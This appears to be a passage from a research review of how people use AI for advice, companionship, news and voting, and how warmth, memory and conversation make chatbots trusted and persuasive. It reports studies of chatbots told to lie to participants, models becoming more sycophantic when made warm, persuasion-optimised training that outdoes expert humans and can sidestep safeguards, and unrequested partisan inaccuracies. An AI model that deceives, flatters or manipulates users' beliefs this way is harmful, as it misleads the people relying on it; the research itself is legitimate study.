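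Estimates of companion use also depend heavily on the definition. The Elon survey found that 27% of American adults who use the internet were "AI companion users", meaning they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, from romantic chat to amusement. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about a cat is not companionship. The survey report doesn't give the number who qualified on amusement alone. He contrasts the 27% with a February survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In a 2025 Common Sense Media study of more than 1,000 teenagers, over 70% had tried AI companions but only about a third used them for friendship or romance, according to The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025).

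The Elon survey also offers some evidence on AI as a go-between. Of its 1,000 companion users, whom the polling firm YouGov interviewed in May 2026, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, equivalent to about 14% of all American adults online. Among the same users, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems at work. None of these figures measures how many messages between friends an AI has drafted or summarised.

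### News

Use of chatbots for news is growing from a low base. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's annual online survey for its Digital News Report reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026, according to the University of Oxford. The share who had used a chatbot for news in the past week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, though Press Gazette noted that it had not risen in the United Kingdom or the United States. Among people under 35, the share was about one in six, as GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported. Far more people use AI for other things. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) cites an earlier survey of six markets in which weekly use of generative AI for any purpose grew from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

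Only 1% of respondents called chatbots their main source of news. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) took this to mean that chatbots supplement other sources rather than replace them. That is probably right for most users today, although people with another main source may still consult only a chatbot about a particular story. GIJN reported that chatbots had begun to take news users from search engines. Where that happens, AI is replacing a search engine rather than a well-informed friend.

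Users would discover an omission by checking the original articles, but The Decoder reported that only 4% regularly click through to them. That figure may be a share of chatbot users or of everyone in the survey. If it is a share of everyone, as many as four in ten weekly users could be clicking through regularly.

All these figures probably understate how much AI filters the news. They count people who chose to use a chatbot, but search engines now show AI summaries to people who only typed in a query. Some of them would tell a pollster they never get news from AI.

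### Elections, by person and by conversation

Elections let researchers compare what people tell pollsters about using AI with what they type to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, that asked 2,140 US adults how they had used AI, or planned to, for the November midterms. In almost the same week, Anthropic randomly sampled 250,000 US conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product, and published the results in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). It covered Election Day in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

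| Source | Dates in 2026 | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 24–28 September | Adults who had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Labow | 24–28 September | Adults who had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
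| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Conversations asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Anthropic | 3 November | Conversations touching on politics | about 10% |
| Anthropic | 3 November | Conversations about elections or voting | over 5% |

About 10% of adults would use AI to decide their vote, but only about one conversation in 10,000 asks for such help. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts people and the second counts conversations. If 1,000 people each have 200 conversations in the weeks before an election, and 100 of them ask once whom to vote for, those 100 are 10% of the people, but their questions are only 0.05% of the conversations. The poll also included people who only planned to ask. September was early, too, and by Election Day the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high. Claude's users may also be unusual, and other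 assistants could show a different pattern.

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with AI depend just as much on what counts as a political conversation. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, put politics at about 0.5% of US conversations, the same share as home furnishing. It counted conversations mainly about politics and public records, whereas Anthropic's September figure of 5.75% included any that touched on politics, policy or social issues. The same analysis found that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. That finding comes from only eight states, but there was almost no change in the 22 states with later primaries.

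Just 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, partly because Claude may decline to choose a candidate, as Taylor found. The other 97% may still have influenced voters. If a voter asks where two candidates stand on rents, the answer counts as information, not advice, but the facts in it may decide her vote.

Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. One reader of the April and May analysis commented that they used chatbots for contests like county council elections, which most people never see in the news. A voter may have no friend with an opinion on such a contest. In that case AI doesn't take a friend's place, but the voter also has no friend's advice to weigh against it.

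### Replacement or addition

Most people who use AI companions still have friends. In the Gallup study, about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, at least three-quarters of companion users would still have one. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed adult companion users, 59% said they would generally rather talk to friends and family, 11% preferred AI and 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to others.

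Other surveys give more reason for concern. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). In a survey of 2,000 adults aged 18 to 29, one in four said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person (The Independent, *‘I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT’*, 2026). This is well above Elon's 11%, perhaps because the respondents were younger or because Elon let people say that they valued both.

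Stated preferences still don't show whether AI has replaced human advisers. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. AI took a human adviser's place only if, without it, they would eventually have told someone, such as a friend. The same uncertainty applies to the people who never followed up an AI's health advice with a professional, since some of them would not have seen a doctor anyway.

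Friendship is also a poor measure of whom people ask for advice. The mother can love her sister, see her every Sunday and still stop asking her about vaccines. A survey of friendships would show that the two are close, but not that the questions had stopped. AI could replace friends as advisers one subject at a time, probably starting with subjects that friends know little about or that are embarrassing to discuss.

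The people with the fewest advisers should be considered separately, because an average can obscure their situation. Gallup found that young people with no friends, in person or online, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. It also found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend, but could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI or AI makes people lonelier. For someone with nobody to ask, a chatbot may be a great improvement, but there would be few people to contradict it if it were wrong.

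To measure whether AI replaces friends as a source of advice, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take advice from an AI and then see whether they consulted friends less often than everyone else did. Even that would not show whose advice people followed. Someone who asks an assistant and follows its advice, someone who asks it but follows her sister's advice instead, and someone who asks it only to win an argument would all tell a pollster that they had used AI for advice. When the assistant and the sister agree, the person may not know which of them convinced her. Pollsters would learn more by asking respondents about the last time an AI and a person gave them conflicting advice, and which one they followed.

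In the Elon survey, which came closest to this, 20% of companion users said their AI was at times more reliable than friends or family. But "reliable" could mean that the AI was right, or only that it was available at any hour.

Counts of users can also miss AI's influence on people who never open a chatbot. If a nurse checks her facts with an AI assistant before advising half the parents in her street, those parents are trusting her, and a survey would correctly record that they asked a person.

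## Parasocial trust in AI

According to premise 3, users trust AI systems in a way that leads them to accept claims. The number of people who ask these systems for advice doesn't show how many believe the answers. People may grow fond of a chatbot and believe it as they would a friend, or they may believe it without any fondness because they think it is usually right. The first explanation fits companion chatbots better and the second fits assistants, and one has considerably stronger evidence than the other.

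### A bond with something that replies

The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in 1956 to explain why people who watched the same television host every week felt that they knew him. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure or artificial character that feels mutual to the person who has it. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme whose presenter talked to each listener as a lover would. The performer controlled the relationship, and a listener who disliked it could only switch off. Because the audience could not answer, the two sides could never get to know each other.

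A chatbot doesn't fit all of this description. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI Companionship Develops* that AI systems can "talk back". A companion chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just typed and, if the chatbot has a memory, on earlier conversations. This makes answers to questionnaires borrowed from television studies harder to interpret. One questionnaire asks people whether they felt that the other party knew they were there. A viewer who says yes about a newsreader is under an illusion, but a chatbot user who says yes may only mean that the chatbot replied.

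The relationship is still one-sided in other respects. The user may grieve if it ends, and the provider can end it or alter the companion's character for every user at once. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of users' distress when an outage or a change to the service cut them off from their companions. People dispute whether an AI system could ever care about a user, but either way, a companion's expressions of concern are a poor guide to whether the provider will keep it running, leave it unchanged or run it in the user's interest.

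Parasocial trust is willingness to accept a source's claims or advice because of a parasocial bond with it, beyond what its record warrants. Someone who believes an AI companion about train times because it has been right about them for a year is relying on its record, which is sensible even if they are also fond of it.

### Loving it and believing it

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. For Baier, trust involves depending on someone's goodwill, so it can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant, for example, took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of betraying them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

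A mother is betrayed if her sister lies to her about a vaccine, but not if her kitchen scales give the wrong weight. A random error by an AI assistant is more like the error in the scales. However, if the assistant's provider had told it to play down the vaccine's side effects, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, even if she had never thought about the company before.

Surveys rarely separate parasocial trust in AI from confidence in its accuracy as a tool. Zhang and Sreepada (2026), in *Seeking With Sentiment*, measured trust among 900 Americans who used generative AI at least twice a week, partly by asking whether they agreed that "Information from GenAI is trustworthy". A person could agree with that because they find the tool accurate, without feeling any personal connection to it.

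A person can be attached to an AI system without relying on what it says, or the reverse. Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every evening. He loves it and misses it during outages, but he checks anything it tells him about his medication. His daughter feels nothing for the assistant she uses at work, but she does whatever it suggests about her pension. She may not trust it in Baier's sense, since bad advice would annoy her much as a wrong map would.

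Whoever controls the father's companion has considerable power over his mood, and probably over his spending, but not much over what he believes about medicine. The daughter's beliefs are more open to influence, although she has no parasocial relationship. Premise 3 could therefore be true even if parasocial trust is rare. In Zhang and Sreepada's survey, emotional attachment averaged 2.7 on a seven-point scale, well below the midpoint, while trust averaged 4.4. Regular users generally seem to be more like the daughter.

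### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to vary a chatbot's warmth in small steps. They call this quality "relationship-seeking", and it includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. A written instruction to be warm is a crude way to produce it, because the user can undo the instruction by asking the chatbot to behave more like a tool.

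Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list, *v*, that researchers add to the model's numbers at a chosen layer while it runs. To find *v*, the team took about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one, and adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.

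They could then control the model's warmth by multiplying *v* by a number, λ. With λ at 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At +1 it was at the warm end of the range and at −1 at the cold end. In preliminary tests, requests to change style partway through a conversation moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but they moved models given only written instructions by about four points. Increasing warmth also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the results that follow may be a response to agreement rather than to warmth.

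In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a value of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (personal matters or British policy), and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

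Every Friday, people in the main trial rated a set of statements from 0 to 100. Compared with those who had cold versions of the AI (λ below zero), those with warm versions (λ above zero) were 6.0 points sadder that the week's conversations were over, felt 10.3 points more understood by the AI, and were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Comfort was high in every group, with an average of 68. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", people rated warm versions 14.5 points closer to a friend than cold ones, although people on average still placed their AI nearer to a tool. Reliance rose by 2.7 points.

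Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and was lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that shows too much feeling makes people uneasy, much as an almost-human robot does. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment, while the cold versions were unlike most products on sale. Switching from an ordinary assistant to a warm companion would probably make less difference than one would expect from the figures above.

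In the first session, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Averaged over the month, people found the two equally helpful. Even so, they became sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting becoming separate from liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

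The evidence for that pattern is weaker than the evidence for the effect of warmth itself. Most of the increase in sadness came in the fourth week, when people were about to lose the model for good, and some of them may have been sorry that a pleasant paid routine was ending. The sense of being understood fell over the same month. When the study finished, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, but Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned them to the two trials. The overall share who said goodbye did not differ clearly between warm and cold versions.

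Kirk and colleagues had participants rate their support for a policy before and after each conversation in which the model argued for it, but the paper gives no results for these ratings. It also leaves further tests of influence, including one in which people discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, for a separate publication. It reports only on beliefs about AI. After four weeks, people who used warm versions of the model were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are actually conscious, though most still thought they were not. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief. The warm versions spoke of having feelings and experiences, so some participants may have believed what the chatbot said about itself.

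### Time, memory and other people's advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a system that remembers the user creates a stronger bond than one that doesn't. 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations. In another, it had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality. In the third, it started afresh each day.

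Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported being more willing to follow its advice. The changes between sessions were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation by the researchers' calculation, but they added up. Personal information had no detectable effect on closeness, and in the first session it seemed to make people less willing to take advice. This was true even of the group with summaries, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the instruction to personalise may itself have made the replies less welcome. Memory also made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although participants clearly noticed it.

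Closeness rose over Akbulut and colleagues' five days, while the sense of being understood fell over Kirk and colleagues' four weeks. These findings may be compatible, because Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly rating after the fifth conversation, which is where the shorter study stopped. People may warm to a chatbot in the first few days and cool towards it later. Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer sessions, so their participants' ratings may also have risen each day for some other reason, such as growing used to the questions.

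Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, then asked some of them to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was given little instruction beyond being a companion and keeping its answers short. People who thought highly of their own companion tended to think highly of the new chatbot too, which suggests that some of the bond comes from the user.

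Hwang and colleagues conclude that feelings about the new chatbot began to converge on feelings about the old companion from the third week. This is true of many of their measures, but it can mislead about the parasocial ones. On a seven-point scale of parasocial interaction, with items such as feeling comfortable "as if I am with a friend", the new chatbot scored 0.56 points below people's own companions in the first week, 1.01 below in the second, 0.92 in the third and 0.64 in the fourth. The gap was about as wide at the end of the month as at the start. The number of participants also fell from 110 to 84, and if those who left liked the chatbot least, their leaving would have raised the later averages.

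Other results on the effects of time are also mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises a three-week study from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which participants did not come to see a chatbot as a friend. It also describes a four-week study of ChatGPT by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, in which people who talked to it for longer were more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. Participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led them to talk for longer.

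Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people felt seeking advice from acquaintances, friends and experts. By the end of the five days, comfort with these human sources had fallen in the groups whose chatbot either started afresh or had summaries of past conversations. It stayed about the same in the group whose chatbot had questionnaire profiles. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

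If that result holds up, it matters for premise 2, because it would mean AI advisers make human ones less attractive. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the fall may have had another cause, such as spending five days thinking about strained relationships. The study also measured comfort rather than behaviour, and a person who feels slightly less comfortable phoning her sister may phone her just as often.

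### From fondness to following advice

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth clearly increased attachment, but its effect on reliance was less than half its effect on sadness and only just statistically significant. The reliance score averaged two measures: whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week, and whether they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. The second is closer to attachment than to reliance as defined here, so the change in what people did may have been smaller or larger than 2.7 points.

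The subject of the conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Confiding in a chatbot may well make people depend on it. Another possible explanation is that a conversation about sleep or a difficult boss produces advice that people can use within days, which a debate about government policy seldom does.

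Akbulut and colleagues included a more direct test of reliance. After the last session, participants collected unusual uses for a household object with suggestions from the AI, believing that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. People whose chatbot had personal information about them accepted as many of these as everyone else did. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but it doesn't show whether closeness makes people less critical, because the groups did not differ in closeness.

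In Zhang and Sreepada's survey, people who were more attached to AI also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to use it for information. The link between attachment and trust was stronger among people who understood AI less and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, among people who thought it riskier. These findings come from a single survey, so attachment could lead to trust, or a run of good answers could lead to both.

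*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) makes the order of events a little clearer. The researchers invited 242 people in the Netherlands to get a recipe from a virtual assistant every weekday for three weeks. The assistant followed a script, greeted people cheerfully and adapted its suggestions to their diets. On the 5th, 10th and 15th days, it also recommended a lemonade from a little-known brand to go with the meal. Participants then rated their attitude to the brand and their trust in the assistant, defined as belief in its competence, benevolence and integrity.

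When people's trust rose between one set of ratings and the next, their attitude to the lemonade tended to improve afterwards. This is better evidence than a single survey because the change in trust came first. But Ischen and colleagues didn't randomly assign trust, so something else, such as a few successful dinners, might have improved people's opinion of the assistant first and of everything connected with it later. Attitudes to lemonade are also very different from beliefs about vaccines, since few people have much reason to resist a new soft drink.

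### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied reliance among people who had little chance to become attached to their adviser. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would have the smoother surface. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for an average of just over a minute each. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and had allowed it to lie. The students knew from the consent form that the study involved some deception, and from the instructions that their adviser might not always be correct.

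The chatbot argued for the right answer in all four opening conversations with one group of students, in two with a second group, and in none with a third, arguing for the wrong answer in the rest. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after every conversation, so they could see how accurate the chatbot was. The second experiment was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers, and the third randomly assigned people to learn them or not. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

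| Final question | Learned the correct answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

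People who learned the correct answers became much more careful with a bad adviser, though not careful enough. In the first experiment, 61% still gave way to a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% who would have changed their answer by chance. People who did not learn the correct answers treated the bad adviser no differently from the good one; the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, people's confidence moved about 45 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's answer, so they were not merely humouring it.

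Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and that this reliance fell mainly when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting as the chatbot proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either GPT-5 or other participants, and everyone learned the correct answers. At the first disagreement, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%. After four correct answers the chatbot persuaded 90%, which was not clearly different from the initial 83%. On this evidence, Barnes's assistant bot, which had to earn people's trust by being right about everyday matters, might hardly need to do so.

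It's less clear that people accepted the answers because an AI gave them. In one version of the third experiment, participants saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" naming an answer, with no argument. Overall, this persuaded 17% of people, against 42% for a conversation. Since these people had been about 95% confident of the right answer, only about 3% would have switched by chance, so some of them did take the AI's word for it. Conversation may have persuaded far more people because non-experts find it hard to tell a fluent explanation from a correct one. Premise 3 as stated is about trust in the source, but arguments that are good, or merely seem good, could persuade many people without that trust.

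The fourth experiment also gives some evidence on whether it matters that people think their adviser is a machine. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, and they still gave way to it more often than people gave way to human advisers. About half of those who talked to a human wrongly guessed that they had an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as those who guessed correctly. The researchers did not assign labels at random, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a label. They also didn't ask how close people felt to their advisers, and a label might well affect closeness more than it affects belief in an answer about billiard balls.

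People were better at resisting false claims when they were more confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and estimated that people who were only 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. At 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. This fits Sperber and Mercier's account, in which vigilance works best on subjects people already know something about.

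A mother who asks an assistant about a vaccine is in much the same position as the people who never learned the correct answers, or a worse one. If the assistant wrongly told her that the MMR vaccine was dangerous and she refused it, her son would most likely stay healthy anyway, at least for a while, and the advice would seem good. But she has more reason to be careful than a student answering quiz questions for course credit. The chatbots in these experiments were also told to mislead people, unlike ordinary assistants, and Jones and colleagues measured beliefs within minutes, so some of the students may have changed their minds back by the next day.

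### Where the chain is weak

None of these studies followed the same people from talking to a chatbot, through growing attached to it and relying on it, to believing something false. There is good evidence that talking to a warm chatbot makes people more attached to it, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the chatbot's manner at random. It's much less clear that attachment grows with time alone. Attachment and reliance are correlated in surveys, but the only randomised evidence that one leads to the other is a small effect of warmth on a mixed measure, and warmth could have produced that effect without attachment. Jones and colleagues provide strong evidence that people who rely on a chatbot can come to believe false things, but their participants had no bond with it.

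Researchers could test for parasocial trust directly by giving two groups an equally accurate chatbot, letting only one group become attached to it, and comparing how readily each group accepts a false claim that neither can check. If the attached group accepted the claim no more readily than the other, companions would threaten beliefs less than Barnes feared. Premise 3 would still hold for people like the widower's daughter, who follows her assistant's advice without feeling any affection for it.

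## What one persuasive conversation with an AI does

The students who deferred to a chatbot that was always wrong had used it for only a few minutes. Most research on AI persuasion also studies brief contact, measuring how far a single conversation with an unfamiliar system moves someone's opinion. If an AI can convince a stranger, it may be able to change what people believe even when they feel no affection for it and don't trust it much.

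### Rate, talk, rate again

In the usual experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to talk with an AI instructed to change their view or with one that chats about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' second ratings, usually after adjusting for the first.

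In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that the sentence was true. One group then talked to an AI that argued against the theory, while a control group talked to an AI about firefighters, American medicine or the merits of cats and dogs. The average rating fell by 14.6 points in the first group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the control group, so the argument accounted for about 13 points of the drop.

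The control group matters because ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the argument. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose first rating was 50 or more. Some of them had probably chosen a higher number than they would have on another day, so their second rating would tend to be lower whatever happened in between. Without a control group, the study would count that drop as an effect of the AI.

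An average drop of 13 points could mean that everyone became a little less sure or that a few people gave up the theory completely. Among people who started above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most people who talked to the AI about their theory still leaned towards believing it afterwards.

Researchers often call a point on such a scale a "percentage point", although it measures how far the average rating moved, not the share of people who changed sides. Below, "points" means points on the scale, and "percentage points" refers to shares of people.

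### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design to find out what makes an AI persuasive. Its three experiments produced 76,977 responses from UK adults and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. They used another AI for most of this checking, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

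A conversation with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversation's effect remained.

The team then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
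| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, but the gap in their persuasiveness was larger than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company had not set out to make the model more persuasive.

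Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training chatbots to be more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore make a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's help, and avoid its safeguards. The most effective post-training method increased persuasiveness by 51%.

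Personalisation had a much smaller effect, although it has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a consultancy claimed it could tailor political messages to individual voters. The researchers gave some models the person's opinion and reasons for holding it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than one point.

They also tested eight instructions on how to argue, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive one told the model to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

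A larger share of claims was false when models were told to use facts. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% under those instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every advantage they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, roughly twice the average across the tested conditions.

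The false claims seem to be a by-product of the method, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model short of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws". Making models more accurate also doesn't always make them less persuasive. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged.

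### Voters, adverts and different models

Opinions about a famous politician are harder to move than opinions about policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The AI moved support towards its candidate by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

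Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest effects, 10 points or more, were among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. By 2024 most Americans had heard nearly all the arguments about Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelics. Anthropic found that voters are also more likely to want an AI's help with ballot measures, so they may consult one most often on the questions where it can influence them most.

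The models had instructions to stay factual, but they made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, in every country and across models. Nobody had asked for this slant, and someone using such a system to compare two candidates might not be able to notice it.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but that figure comes from different studies than the AI results and measures different outcomes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) directly compared adverts with AI in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with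 an AI raised it by 20.3. In their test on the minimum wage, the video failed to play, so they used a figure from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The AI's effect was again larger, at 13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9 for the video.

The comparison favours the AI in one respect, which is that people spent much longer on the conversation than on the video. The typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison shows what a campaign could gain from a voter who is willing to talk, but most voters aren't. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites earlier work by Chen and others in which the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot made it hard to use on a large scale.

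Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, compared four of the newest models then available, each arguing against the participant's existing view. After subtracting the change in the control group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. These figures combine results from two issues and have wide margins of error, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues. Claude had also come first and Grok generally last in August.

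The instruction to use facts, copied word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues, made some models more persuasive and others less. It raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A technique that works for one model may therefore backfire with another.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

A short campaign video is a fairly weak comparison for an AI persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with stronger persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, some with an AI and some with a human persuader. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

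The human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten policy questions on which they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers in every group except the ordinary members of the public could win up to £1,000.

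Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters, and led on all ten questions. After the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people they assessed individually in the first two studies did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

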